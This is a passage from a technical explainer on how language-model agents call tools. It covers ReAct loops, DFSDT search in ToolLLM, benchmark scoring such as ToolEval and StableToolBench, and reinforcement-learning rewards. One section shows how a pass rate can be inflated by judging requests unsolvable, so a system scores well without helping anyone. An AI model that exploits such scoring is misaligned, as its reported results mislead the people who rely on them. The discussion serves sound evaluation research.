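Workflow:   aₜ = w(x, o₁, …, oₜ₋₁), where a programmer wrote w before the request
Program:    p ~ π( · | x ), then aₜ = p(o₁, …, oₜ₋₁)
```

A workflow can also call the model to generate text along the way. Workflows and programs can both respond to results, for instance by stopping if every flight costs too much, but someone has to write the rule before any result arrives. In a loop, the model chooses what to do next after each result.

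### ReAct's original experiments

The combination of written reasoning, calls and results in the flight example comes from *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022). In *ReAct*, the model's next action can be either a call or a "thought" in ordinary language. A thought adds text to the context, which may help the model choose its next call, but it has no effect outside the model and returns no result.

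The researchers gave the main model, PaLM (540 billion parameters), one to six worked examples written by people, and did not train it. For factual questions, the model could search for a Wikipedia page, look up a phrase on that page, or finish with an answer. They also tested it in ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, and WebShop, a simulated shop with 1.18 million products. The table gives the percentage of correct answers or completed tasks.

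| Benchmark | Thoughts only | Calls only | ReAct |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that combine several facts) | 29.4 | 25.7 | 27.4 |
| FEVER (checking claims) | 56.3 | 58.9 | 60.9 |
| ALFWorld | Not tested | 45 | 71 |
| WebShop | Not tested | 30.1 | 40.0 |

The ALFWorld scores come from the best of six prompts for each method. ReAct averaged 57 over its six prompts, and its worst score, 48, was above the best score without thoughts. On WebShop, human experts reached 59.6.

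On HotpotQA, ReAct did slightly worse than reasoning without tools. To find out why, the researchers read 200 attempts from the two methods. Invented facts or reasoning caused 56% of the failures without tools and none of ReAct's. But reasoning errors caused 47% of ReAct's failures, compared with 16% of those without tools, and ReAct sometimes kept repeating the same thought and call. Another 23% of its failures followed searches that found nothing useful. The highest scores, 35.1 on HotpotQA and 64.6 on FEVER, came from combining ReAct with a majority vote among attempts made without tools.

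A later study, *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024), questioned whether the thoughts were responsible for ReAct's gains. It found that performance on tasks such as ALFWorld depended mainly on how closely the worked examples resembled the new task. Even replacing words in the examples with synonyms could affect the results. This weakens the case that ReAct makes models plan better. It is less of a problem for the loop itself, since a model still has to read a search result before acting on it.

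### Stopping and trying again

A loop needs a rule for ending. In the code above, a reply without a tool call ends the task. ReAct used a `finish` action for its factual questions. Under either rule, the model can stop too early. For example, it might tell the user that the flight is in the calendar even though the call at step 3 failed. It can also continue without making progress.

Harnesses therefore often limit the number of steps, as Anthropic's *Building effective agents* notes. A low limit interrupts tasks that are going well, and a high one lets the model waste more calls. Yao and colleagues allowed seven steps on HotpotQA and five on FEVER because further steps did not improve the results. Only 0.84% of the HotpotQA attempts that ended in a correct answer took seven steps. When the model reached the limit, one of their combined methods switched to the majority vote. Harnesses can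 also pause to ask a person for help.

Trying again matters more as tasks get longer. If each step succeeds 85% of the time and nothing corrects a failure, a ten-step task succeeds only 0.85¹⁰ = 20% of the time. Wang and colleagues calculate how much a harness can improve on this if it checks each step and repeats the ones that seem to have failed:

```text
r  = p(1 − α) + (1 − p)α
p* = pα(1 − rᵏ) / (1 − r)
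```

Here p is the chance that one attempt succeeds, α is how often the check is right, and k is the maximum number of attempts. The first line gives r, the chance that the check reports a failure, rightly or wrongly. The second gives p*, the chance that the step ends in a success that the check recognises. For ten steps with p = 0.85, the formula gives these results:

| Attempts allowed per step | Accuracy of the check | Chance of completing the task |
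|---|---|---|
| 1, with no check | | 20% |
| 3 | 100% | 97% |
| 3 | 90% | 74% |
| 3 | 50% | 5% |

If a check is no better than a coin toss, retrying is worse than accepting the first attempt, because the harness often discards a success. Wang and colleagues argue that checking is easy in software because programs report errors, whereas a robot may be unable to detect whether it has picked up a cup. But some mistakes produce no error, such as requesting the weather for the wrong Paris.

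The formula also assumes that each attempt has the same chance of success, regardless of what happened before. A model that repeats the same faulty call will do worse than the formula predicts, and one that uses the error message to correct the call may do better. The formula doesn't account for side effects either. If the harness wrongly records a successful `add_event` call as a failure, the retry adds the flight to the calendar a second time.

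### The growing context

Each time around the loop, the model reads the whole history again. Suppose the instructions, schemas and request take up b tokens, and each step adds d more. Over n runs, the model reads this many tokens in total:

```text
n × b + d × n(n − 1) / 2
```

If b is 2,000 and d is 500, five runs require 15,000 tokens and 20 runs require 135,000, so four times as many runs need nine times as many tokens. Caching reduces the cost by letting a provider reuse its earlier processing of the unchanged beginning of the context, but the history still takes up space in the context window.

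Harnesses can also shorten the history, usually by replacing older parts with a summary. This is called compaction, and OpenAI supports it for GPT-6. The model's next action then depends on the summary instead of the full record. If the summary leaves out the calendar entry, the model may create it again.

Some information goes out of date, so it is better to replace it than to keep it. Wang and colleagues' robot harness supplies new camera images before each decision because old ones may no longer match the room. In a simple loop, however, an old flight price stays in the context beside the new one.

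### Calls written as code

A loop runs the model again before every new round of calls, even when the next steps are obvious. To check all the nearby airports, the model could instead write one program:

```python
flights = []
for airport in ["LHR", "LGW", "STN", "LTN"]:
    flights += search_flights(airport, "LIS", "2027-03-12")
cheap = [f for f in flights if f["price"] < 150]
if cheap:
    best = min(cheap, key=lambda f: f["price"])
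    add_event("Flight to Lisbon", best["departs"], best["arrives"])
    print(best)
else:
    print("Nothing under £150.")
```

This program resembles the fixed workflow, but the model wrote it for this request. It makes up to five calls after a single run of the model, and the full list of flights never enters the context. If `add_event` fails, the program crashes, because the model wrote no code for that case. A harness with a loop can show the model the error message and let it write a corrected program. If the program crashed after adding the event, though, running it all again would create a duplicate. For this reason, Anthropic recommends the method for operations that are safe to repeat.

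In *Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested CodeAct, a loop in which the model wrote Python code and then read its output or error message in each round. The researchers compared this with calls written as JSON or in a fixed text format, using 17 models and 82 tasks that typically needed several tools. Code had the highest success rate, or tied for it, for 12 of the models. The best-performing model, a version of GPT-4, solved 74.4% of the tasks with code in an average of 5.5 rounds, and 53.7% with the text format in an average of 7.7 rounds.

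Most of this advantage seems to come from combining calls. In a separate test where each task needed only one call, code was the best format for eight of the 17 models. Some weaker models also did worse with code on the longer tasks. Claude Instant, for example, solved 20.7% with code and 31.7% with JSON. The longer tasks also made stopping easier than it would be in real use, because an attempt ended only when the model submitted a correct answer or had used all ten rounds.

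Anthropic introduced the same idea for its Claude models in November 2025 as programmatic tool calling. In its example, a manager asks which of 20 employees exceeded their travel budget. With ordinary calls, more than 2,000 expense items enter the context and Claude has to add them up. With a program, only the names and totals of the two or three people who overspent enter the context. On complex research tasks, average token use fell by 37%, from 43,588 to 27,297. Accuracy on an internal test of finding information rose from 25.6% to 28.5%.

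OpenAI added programmatic tool calling with GPT-5.6 and kept it for GPT-6. OpenAI recommends it for tasks with many calls where the model does not need to make a new judgement after each one. In the Heathrow search, a program can easily find the cheapest of four airports, but if all of them are too expensive, the model has to decide whether to try another day or ask the user for a larger budget.

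The largest recent comparison, *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (Patel, Sen and colleagues, 2026), tested 14 models on 309 tasks from BFCL v4, a function-calling benchmark. Code did at least as well as JSON for 11 models, whose average score rose from 78.0% with JSON to 82.3% with code. The other three scored 20 to 27 points lower with code, which brought the average for all 14 slightly below that of JSON (77.0% against 78.6%).

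Those three models, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4-mini, often wrote the characters `\n` where the code needed an actual line break, so any program longer than one line failed. Patel and colleagues conclude that success with code depends on a model's generation, but GPT-5.4-mini is newer than GPT-5-nano, which did not have this problem. Developers therefore have to test the particular model they plan to use.

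Code took about half as long as JSON on chains of calls for 13 of the 14 models. GPT-5 took 2.8 times as long with code because it reasoned at length before writing the program. Code needed 1.5 times as many input tokens on these chains because the instructions for writing programs are long. For independent calls, code became cheaper than JSON at about 26 calls, because a short loop can replace a long list of JSON calls. Claude Sonnet 5 began to leave out calls when it had to write more than 70 at once in JSON, but it made all 100 with code.

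The functions in these tests only returned the arguments they received, so in the chains written as code, the model had to work out the intermediate results itself. One task was to find the circumference of a circle and then the perimeter of a square with sides of that length. A model can calculate a circumference without a tool, but it would need one to look up the price of a flight. The tests therefore show that models can write several correct calls in one program, but they do not measure how well those programs handle results the model could not have predicted.

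### Choosing between a workflow and an agent

*Building effective agents* uses the term "agentic systems" for any of these arrangements that combine models and tools over several steps. It distinguishes workflows, in which code written in advance determines the path, from agents, in which the model directs its own process and use of tools. Anthropic adds that agents are often simple to build, since most are just models using tools in a loop and responding to the results.

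A loop is not enough to make a system an agent under this definition. In one of Anthropic's workflows, a model writes a draft, a second model criticises it and the first revises it, repeatedly. This counts as a workflow because the code fixes the cycle. Another of Anthropic's workflows is harder to classify, because a central model decides how to divide a task into parts, which it hands to other models before combining their answers. A program like the one for the four airports also falls between the two categories, because the model determines the path, but before it has seen any results.

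Anthropic advises developers to start with the simplest design that works. For many applications, one well-designed request to a model, with retrieved documents and examples, is enough. Workflows suit well-defined tasks where consistency matters. Agents suit open-ended problems where nobody can predict the number of steps, but they cost more and errors are more likely to build up. Anthropic recommends testing them extensively in an isolated environment first.

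In *Learning to Construct Practical Agentic Systems* (2026), Kumar, Lei and colleagues provide some evidence for this advice. They built workflows by hand for 19 tasks, ranging from tax calculations to medical records, and compared them with a ReAct loop that had the same tools and the same model, DeepSeek-V3.1. The workflows averaged 0.64 and cost $0.70 per 100 examples, while the loop averaged 0.56 and cost $1.66. On a set of financial questions, the workflow scored 0.75 and the loop only 0.32.

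The comparison favoured the workflows, however, because the researchers had spent about six weeks refining them, while the loop used a default prompt. The difference in scores therefore reflects the programmers' knowledge of each task as well as the architecture. Even so, the loop did better on seven of the 19 tasks, including simulated customer service for a shop (0.56 against 0.52). A single request without tools sometimes did better than both, scoring 0.93 on questions about a small table of penguins, compared with 0.72 for the loop and 0.63 for the workflow.

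Six weeks of work on a workflow may be worthwhile for a travel company that receives the same kind of flight request thousands of times a day, but a general assistant can't have a workflow ready for everything its users might ask. *Separating Intelligence from Execution* (2026) describes a compromise for recurring tasks. A model explores the available MCP tools and composes a workflow once, and the system then runs it as often as necessary without using a model.

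## How ToolLLM searches for a chain of calls

ToolLLM (Qin et al., 2023) uses a search that lets a model abandon a line of calls and resume from an earlier point. A ReAct loop follows a single path, so if the model misreads a result at the second step, the mistake stays in its context and can spoil every later step. Qin and colleagues used the search to produce training data for their model, ToolLLaMA, and then to run the trained model. In their tests, the search raised ChatGPT's success rate from 35.3% to 63.8%, though later tests with stricter scoring found a much smaller gain.

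### Building ToolBench

The training data, called ToolBench, came from the API marketplace RapidAPI, where one tool often contains several APIs. A weather tool might have one API for forecasts and another for past rainfall. Qin and colleagues started with 10,853 tools and 53,190 APIs. They tested the APIs and dropped those that did not work, responded too slowly, or returned error messages or raw web-page code. This left 3,451 tools and 16,464 APIs.

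When ChatGPT wrote requests for small samples of these APIs, each prompt contained the APIs' documentation and three example requests written by people. ChatGPT had to write ten requests per prompt, each needing two to five APIs, and to make up details such as street names. The requests are of three types:

| Type | Tools needed | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| I1 | One tool, usually several of its APIs | 87,413 |
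| I2 | Several tools from one category, such as finance | 84,815 |
| I3 | Several tools from one collection, a narrower group that can cut across categories | 25,251 |

The researchers drew the tools for I2 and I3 from a single category or collection because tools picked at random from the whole marketplace rarely fit into one sensible request. The requests could still be contrived. In one of the prompt's examples, a user wants cat facts and basketball news to help name a kitten after Kobe, and a hotel in Houston where they can hold a party for it.

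ChatGPT then searched for a solution to each request, and software ran its calls on the real APIs. The software removed unimportant fields from any response over 1,024 tokens and cut off whatever still exceeded the limit. The researchers kept only the successful paths, which gave them 126,486 request-solution pairs, about 64% of the number of requests.

### The search algorithm

The search method is called DFSDT, short for "depth-first search-based decision tree". Each node in the tree is a call together with its result, and the path from the root to a node is the history that the model sees there. Besides the APIs, the model has a function for finishing, which it can use either to give an answer or to give up. In simplified form, the search works like this:

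```python
node = root                            # the request and the tools
while steps_left():
    step = model(node.history, different_from=node.children)
    if step.gives_answer:
        return step.answer             # stop at the first complete path
    if step.gives_up:
        node = earlier_node(node)      # abandon this branch
    else:
        node = node.add_child(step, run(step))
```

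When the search returns to an earlier node, the harness adds a message to the model's context. The message lists the actions the model has already tried at that point and tells it to choose a different one.

A classical depth-first search would generate several possible calls at each node, rank them and follow the best. Ranking n candidates takes roughly n log n comparisons, each requiring another run of the model. Qin and colleagues found that the first candidate was usually the best, so DFSDT generates one call at a time and tries another only after the model gives up. If the model never gives up, DFSDT behaves exactly like a ReAct loop.

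Suppose a user wants the price in pounds of a train from Lisbon to Porto. The tools, numbers and results in this tree are invented:

```text
Request: train fare, Lisbon to Porto, 12 March, in pounds
├── 1. find_station("Lisbon")              → station 88 (Ohio, US)
│   └── 2. fares(88, "Porto", "12 March")      → no trains found
│       └── 3. fares(88, "Porto", "13 March")      → no trains found
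│           └── give up
└── 4. find_station("Lisboa Oriente")      → station 305 (Portugal)
    └── 5. fares(305, "Porto", "12 March")     → €30
        └── 6. convert(30, "EUR", "GBP")           → £26
            └── answer: £26
```

The mistake happens at call 1, where the tool returns a station in Lisbon, Ohio. The model keeps that station and tries another date, which can't help. A plain ReAct run would end when the model gave up after call 3 or reached its step limit trying more dates. DFSDT returns to the root, where station 88 is no longer in the history, and prompts the model for a call other than `find_station("Lisbon")`.

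A ReAct run could also have succeeded if the model had responded to "Ohio" by searching for the station again. The search is useful only when the model fails to correct itself within a branch. The search also depends on the model giving up on a branch. If the model had instead answered that no trains run from Lisbon to Porto, DFSDT would have accepted that answer as the end of a complete path and stopped.

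### ReAct and DFSDT at equal cost

DFSDT makes more calls than a single ReAct run, so it might do better just by having more chances. To test this, Qin and colleagues also ran ReAct repeatedly until it had cost as much as DFSDT, and counted a request as passed if any run succeeded. The table shows the percentage of requests that ChatGPT passed:

| Method | I1 | I2 | I3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
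| ReAct, one run | 37.8 | 40.6 | 27.6 | 35.3 |
| ReAct, repeated at equal cost | 49.4 | 49.4 | 34.6 | 44.5 |
| DFSDT | 58.0 | 70.6 | 62.8 | 63.8 |

Extra attempts account for about nine points of the gain, which leaves 19 for other features of the search. Each new ReAct run starts over and may repeat the same mistake. DFSDT can keep a good start to a chain and prompt the model not to repeat failed calls. The experiment doesn't separate these two advantages, so a list of failed first calls might also have helped the repeated ReAct runs.

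DFSDT's advantage over ReAct was largest for requests that needed several tools. ToolLLM concludes that DFSDT can solve requests that ReAct could not answer no matter how many times it ran, but the paper tested only as many ReAct runs as the equal budget allowed.

### The search program and the trained model

Qin and colleagues doubled ToolLLaMA's context length to 8,192 tokens to make room for API responses. They then fine-tuned it for two passes over the ToolBench solutions, which ChatGPT had produced.

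The main test used 1,100 new requests in six groups. Some groups involved tools from the training data, some involved new tools in familiar categories, and some involved new categories. These are the average pass rates:

| Model | ReAct | DFSDT | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 57.2 | 71.1 | 13.9 |
| ToolLLaMA | 29.0 | 66.7 | 37.7 |
| ChatGPT | 40.2 | 64.8 | 24.6 |
| Text-Davinci-003 | 16.5 | 43.1 | 26.6 |
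| Claude 2 | 6.8 | 22.6 | 15.8 |
| Vicuna and Alpaca | 0 | 0 | 0 |

ChatGPT's ReAct score is higher here than in the earlier comparison mostly because I3, its weakest type, is one of six groups in this average, whereas it was one of three types in the earlier one.

Vicuna and Alpaca, which other researchers had fine-tuned from LLaMA for general conversation, passed nothing with either method. A search cannot help a model that never makes a successful chain of calls, and ToolLLaMA learned to make such chains through training. It scored 11 points below its teacher, ChatGPT, when both used ReAct, but two points above it when both used the DFSDT search. ChatGPT with the search also scored higher than GPT-4 with ReAct. ToolLLaMA's score of 66.7 therefore measures the model and the search program together.

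The model and the program also share the decisions. The model writes the calls and decides when to give up or answer, while the program restores the earlier history, requires a different call and enforces the step limit.

A model can learn to do part of the program's work. ToolLLaMA was trained only on successful paths, so its training data left out the branches that ChatGPT had abandoned. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Advancing Tool-Augmented Large Language Models*, used those branches to make pairs of good and bad choices. In the train example, calls 1 and 4 both follow directly from the request, so they would form a pair in which the model should prefer call 4. The researchers trained a model on about 8,200 such pairs, using a method that makes the preferred choice more likely and the other less likely.

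With DFSDT, this model took an average of 22.6 steps to finish a request, compared with 32.1 without the extra training. Its pass rate rose from 53% to 65%. However, the pass rate in this study is a weak measure because an attempt passed if it ended with an answer that contained no words such as "sorry". Some of the increase could come from the model answering more often.

More recent work lets the model control the search. In *TreeFlex* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a model reads a short summary of every node, picks one to resume and writes an instruction for what to do there. The harness only saves and restores the nodes. After reinforcement learning, a model with four billion parameters answered 48.8% of a set of difficult research questions this way, compared with 41.5% for a ReAct loop with the same context limit. A trained model can therefore choose where to go back to, so the search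 does not need DFSDT's fixed rule.

### How ToolEval scores an attempt

Qin and colleagues had ChatGPT judge each attempt instead of comparing it with a fixed answer, partly because the data behind a live API can change from day to day. Their evaluator, ToolEval, produces a pass rate and a win rate.

For the pass rate, the judge first decides whether the available tools could solve the request. It then looks at how the attempt ended:

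| Request | Outcome of the attempt | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Solvable | The answer fully resolves the request | Pass |
| Solvable | The tools returned useful data, but the answer is incomplete or a refusal | Fail |
| Solvable | The model gave up after a few calls | Fail |
| Solvable | The model gave up after trying all the APIs and learning nothing useful | Pass |
| Unsolvable | The model gave up or said it could not help | Pass |
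| Unsolvable | The model invented a successful result | Fail |

The judge can also mark an attempt as unsure. It gives at least four verdicts on each attempt, and the majority decides.

To calculate the win rate, the judge compares each attempt with ChatGPT's ReAct attempt at the same request. An attempt that passed beats one that failed. If both passed or both failed, the judge prefers the one with the more complete and accurate answer, a better explanation of any failure, more progress, more APIs tried and fewer redundant calls. A tie counts as half a win. With DFSDT, GPT-4 had a win rate of 70.4%, ChatGPT 64.3% and ToolLLaMA 60.0%. ToolLLaMA won fewer comparisons than ChatGPT, its teacher, although it passed slightly more requests.

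ToolEval's judgments matched those of human annotators on 87.1% of pass verdicts and 80.3% of comparisons, using 300 requests for each method. Perfect agreement was impossible because human experts often disagreed about which solution was better. Some preferred a quick answer from a few APIs, while others wanted the model to check the information with several.

The evaluation rules also favour searching. A model that tries every API and fails can still pass, and trying more APIs counts in its favour when the judge compares two attempts. DFSDT is likely to try more APIs than a single ReAct run, and more likely to try them all.

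### What the pass rate counted

Passing attempts at unsolvable requests makes sense if the tools really can't do the job, since giving up is then the right response. But it also lets a system raise its score without helping anyone. Du, Wei and Zhang (2024), in *AnyTool*, write the pass rate as follows:

```text
pass rate = (unsolvable + solved) / (unsolvable + solved + unsolved)
```

If the judge labels 60 of 100 requests unsolvable and the model solves 10 of the other 40, the pass rate is 70%, though the model has solved only a quarter of the requests it could have solved. When Du and colleagues gave a system randomly chosen APIs, the judge labeled nearly every request unsolvable and the pass rate was 99.0%.

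They then removed the unsolvable requests by hand, which left 632, and counted only the solved ones as passes. ToolLLaMA with DFSDT now scored 25.6%, down from the original 66.7%. DFSDT still helped the OpenAI models, but by less than before, raising GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT, from 28.3% to 33.5% and GPT-4 from 29.6% to 38.9%. The researchers used GPT-4 as the judge because it agreed with people on 96.5% of a sample of solutions from the researchers' own system, compared with 73.9% for GPT-3.5.

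Guo, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *StableToolBench*, found an even more direct problem with the comparison between ReAct and DFSDT. They ran each method three times on the same 200 requests, with GPT-3.5 as both the model and the judge. (They call the first method chain of thought, but it is the single chain of calls that the ToolLLM paper calls ReAct.) The table gives the lowest and highest results:

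| | Single chain | DFSDT |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rate (%) | 31.5–37.5 | 46.5–55.0 |
| Requests judged unsolvable | 23–40 | 54–68 |
| Answers judged to solve the request | 16–20 | 17–22 |

DFSDT had a much higher pass rate but produced hardly any more correct answers. The difference came mainly from the judge, which labeled more requests unsolvable after a DFSDT run even though the requests were identical. This test was in February 2024, when many of the APIs no longer worked, so it does not prove that the same thing happened in 2023. But the original experiments used the same kind of judge and similar rules, so the jump from 35.3% to 63.8% probably overstates how many more requests the search solved.

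### APIs that change or vanish

ToolBench's use of real APIs made it realistic but made its results hard to reproduce. When Guo and colleagues repeated part of the original test, ToolLLaMA's pass rate fell from the reported 57.0% to 34.0% with DFSDT, and from 25.0% to 15.0% with a single chain. They also tried a call to each of the 16,464 APIs, and only 44.4% succeeded. About a quarter of all the APIs failed because ToolBench's processed copies of their documentation contained errors, which the researchers corrected. Others had moved, changed their parameters or no longer allowed access.

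StableToolBench replaces the live APIs with a virtual server. When a model makes a call, the server looks for a saved response to the same call. If there is none, it tries the real API, and if that fails, GPT-4 generates a plausible response from the documentation and up to five real examples. The server saves the new response for next time. With this server, making half of a set of working APIs unavailable had little effect on the scores.

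The benchmark also fixes the set of requests in advance. Three language models voted on which ones were solvable, which left 765 of the original 1,100, and GPT-4 replaced GPT-3.5 as the judge. These are the new average scores:

| Model | Single chain | DFSDT |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 46.6 | 63.0 |
| GPT-4 | 48.2 | 58.5 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 53.1 | 60.6 |
| ToolLLaMA | 33.9 | 46.6 |

The search still helped every model when the judge could no longer label a request unsolvable, but the gains were only 7 to 16 points, and ToolLLaMA no longer matched GPT-3.5. These results are better evidence for DFSDT than the original scores, though they give less support to the claim that ToolLLaMA had matched its teacher model.

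StableToolBench can test whether a model finds and uses the right API, but not whether the final answer is true, because its API responses can be simulated. A simulated weather service, for example, returns a reasonable temperature rather than the real one. In a small human check, the new judge, GPT-4, was right about whether an answer solved the request in only 74% of cases, compared with 68% for GPT-3.5.

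A later version of the benchmark weakens the case for searching. For *StableToolBench-MirrorAPI*, Guo, Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained a seven-billion-parameter model to imitate more than 7,000 real APIs and used it as the simulator. ToolLLaMA scored 22.8% with a single chain and 22.9% with DFSDT, while GPT-4o scored 32.0% and 30.9%. The researchers suggest that fewer APIs failed, so there was less to gain from going back and trying again. If so, much of DFSDT's earlier advantage came from working around broken tools. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the 2024 version also compensated for broken APIs and the search still helped there. The two versions also used different simulators and judges, and either difference could have affected the result.

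Real tools break, and a benchmark where they always respond does little to test how a model would cope. Unlike StableToolBench, the benchmark in *Beyond Function Calling* (2026) deliberately makes tools unreliable but keeps every task solvable, so a model has to notice the fault and find another way.

Researchers still use StableToolBench's solvable requests, now with more checks on the judge. *ToolOmni* (2026), for example, scores its results with several judge models and reports a correlation of 0.847 with human ratings. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026) criticises ToolLLM's 87.1% and similar figures because they come from small samples and don't show whether a judge does worse on harder tasks. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) reports that repeated evaluation of the same setup on another benchmark, LiveMCPBench, changed the overall score by 18.9 points.

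*ToolMATH* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2026) avoids both live APIs and AI judges by using mathematics problems with a single correct answer. It turns the steps of solved problems into 12,369 small Python tools, which always return the same result for the same input, and software can check the final answer exactly. But the strongest models hardly need the tools. GPT-5 answered 99.2% of the questions correctly and called a tool on only 3.9% of them, so its score is weak evidence of how well it uses tools.

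### Actions that cannot be undone

When DFSDT abandons a branch, it restores the model's earlier context but doesn't undo the effects of its calls. This does no harm if the calls only look things up, as in the train example. But suppose a model books a hotel in Porto, then finds that there are no trains on that date and abandons the branch. The search drops the booking's result from the history, but the booking remains, and the model may book a second hotel for another date, much as a loop can duplicate a calendar entry.

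ToolLLM's prompt includes the warning that "state changes are irreversible, and you cannot return to a previous state". This is true of a hotel booking but not of the model's context, which DFSDT returns to an earlier state.

*Revisable by Design* (2026) makes the same distinction formally. It divides an agent's state into its context, which software can always roll back by deleting text, and the changes its actions have made in the world, which software can only partly roll back. A database query changes nothing, so it doesn't need to be undone. At the other extreme, some actions are impossible or impractical to reverse. If tools were labeled by class, a search program could freely try those that change nothing and ask the user before using those whose effects can't practically be reversed.

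Some later systems restore the environment as well as the context. For programming tasks, Li and colleagues' harness saves a snapshot of the code at each node and reloads it when the model returns there. Websites are harder to restore because the same clicks don't always lead to the same page, so *WebOperator* (2025) tries returning to the earlier page in a parallel browser tab and checks the result before relying on it. Neither method can undo sent emails or payments.

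Rolling back can also erase useful information. DFSDT shows the model which actions it has already tried at a node but drops the detailed history of what went wrong further down the branch. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) gives the agent a rollback tool that it must give a reason to use. The agent then returns to an earlier state with a lesson from the failed attempt. In the train example, the lesson might be that station 88 is in Ohio.

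A program can also explore without acting. In *Seer* (2026), a model proposes several calls at each step and a simulator predicts the tools' responses. The program searches through these simulated sequences, runs only the most promising first call for real, then searches again from its actual result. Abandoned branches use computing time but don't result in real hotel bookings. The simulator's errors can distort the ranking of calls. For example, if it placed station 88 in Portugal, the search would favour the wrong train. The program therefore limits how far ahead it searches.

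## Training tool use on the outcome of tasks

ToolLLaMA learned by copying ChatGPT's successful attempts, so its training included none of its own mistakes. If a model trained this way writes the wrong airport code and gets an error, it has to continue from a history unlike any in its training data. *StateAlign* (Lu, Chaudhury and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a general limit of imitation, because a fixed set of demonstrations can't cover every error a model might make.

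Reinforcement learning trains the model on its own attempts. A harness runs the model's calls on real or simulated tools, a checker scores the result, and training makes the choices in higher-scoring attempts more likely. Developers can then train the model without recording the right calls for every task, as long as they have a reliable way to tell whether an attempt succeeded.

### From scores to training

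Many recent projects use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model attempts the same task several times, and each attempt gets an "advantage" that compares its reward with the others:

```text
advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation
```

Suppose a model makes four attempts at the Lisbon flight request, and the checker gives 1 point if a flight under £150 ends up in the calendar:

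| Attempt | What the model did after finding Heathrow too expensive | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tried Stansted and added the £94 flight | 1 | +1 |
| 2 | Told the user there were no cheap flights | 0 | −1 |
| 3 | Added the £182 flight anyway | 0 | −1 |
| 4 | Tried Stansted, left out the date, then corrected the entry | 1 | +1 |

The mean reward is 0.5. Every reward differs from it by 0.5, so the standard deviation is also 0.5, and the advantages are (1 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 1 and (0 − 0.5) / 0.5 = −1.

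Training then raises the probability of the tokens the model wrote in attempts 1 and 4 and lowers that of the tokens in attempts 2 and 3. All four attempts began with the same Heathrow search, so the effects on that call roughly cancel out. Most of the change comes where the attempts diverge, such as in the decision to try Stansted. The method is crude because every token in an attempt gets the same advantage, so training on attempt 4 makes both the faulty calendar entry and its correction more likely.

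If only one attempt had succeeded, its advantage would have been 1.73 and that of each of the other three −0.58, so a rare success has a larger effect. If all four had succeeded or all four had failed, every advantage would have been zero and the model would have learned nothing from the group. Developers therefore look for tasks that the model can solve some of the time.

### Leaving out the text from tools

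The record of an attempt contains both the model's text and text from tools. Developers apply a mask that multiplies each token's contribution to the loss by 1 if the model wrote it and by 0 if a tool returned it. For a sequence of a call, its result, a second call, its result and an answer, the mask is 1, 0, 1, 0, 1. Without the mask, training would raise the probability of the search results in a successful attempt, which would teach the model to write flight prices itself. The masked results still affect what the model writes next.

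*Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of the mask while training Qwen2.5-7B to answer questions with a search engine. Across seven datasets, the model answered an average of 43.1% of questions correctly with the mask and 34.3% without it.

### Rewards for the final answer

Jin and colleagues gave the model a reward of 1 if its final answer exactly matched the reference answer and 0 if it didn't. They gave no direct reward for searching, but the model learned to search more often as training went on. It averaged 43.1% across seven datasets, five of which were not used in training. A Qwen2.5-7B model that received retrieved passages once, before answering, averaged 30.4%, and one trained by reinforcement learning without a search engine averaged 27.6%.

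In *ReTool*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct to run Python code while solving mathematics problems. They first fine-tuned it on worked solutions that contained code, then used reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else. They gave no bonus for code that ran, so that the model would have fewer ways to earn reward without solving the problem. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on two years of AIME, an American competition for secondary-school students.

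| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only, with code | 40.9 | 34.5 |
| Reinforcement learning without code | 40.0 | 36.7 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning with code | 67.0 | 49.3 |

The model without code also started with imitation, and it trained for 1,080 steps, while the model with code trained for 400. The large gain therefore came from combining the tool with practice in using it. The experiment doesn't show how well imitation could have worked with more or better demonstrations.

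### Rewards for each call

A reward for the final answer allows any route to it, but it reduces a long attempt to a single number. Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2025), in *ToolRL*, instead scored each response against reference calls. A response gets up to 1 point for its format and between −3 and 3 for the content of its calls:

```text
content reward = 6 × (points earned / points available) − 3
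```

Suppose the reference call is `get_weather` with the city "Paris, France" and the unit "celsius", and the model writes the same call with the city "Paris". The model earns three of the four available points, one each for the tool's name, the argument names and the unit. The content reward is 6 × 3/4 − 3 = 1.5, and the format point brings the total reward to 2.5 out of a maximum of 4. An all-or-nothing reward would treat this call the same as a call to the wrong tool. Partial credit still depends on exact matching, so the model loses a point for "Paris" even if the weather service would have understood it.

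Qian and colleagues trained four models on 4,000 examples and compared the results with imitation of solutions to the same examples. These are the overall scores on BFCL, the function-calling benchmark:

| Model | Before training | Imitation | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 19.4 | 40.7 | 46.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 33.0 | 42.0 | 53.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 42.0 | 36.5 | 58.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 22.1 | 44.2 | 44.1 |

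Reinforcement learning did better for all three Qwen models but not for Llama. It did not fully address the weakness of imitation, because the researchers had split longer conversations into single steps. At each step, the model continued from the recorded history, so it never had to deal with the consequences of its own previous call. Training this way takes few resources because the reward can come from matching names and arguments without running any tools, as *SpaceTools* (2025) notes of a similar method.

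Lu and colleagues compare rewards more directly, using one model, Qwen3-8B, and one set of training tasks. The first column gives its accuracy on BFCL's multi-turn tasks. The second shows how often it hallucinated a tool when none was available, so lower is better.

| Reward | Accuracy | Hallucinated tools |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 45.5 | 59.8 |
| Each step, all or nothing | 51.9 | 55.6 |
| Each step, with ToolRL's partial credit | 53.0 | 55.5 |
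| Outcome of a short interaction | 53.0 | 62.2 |

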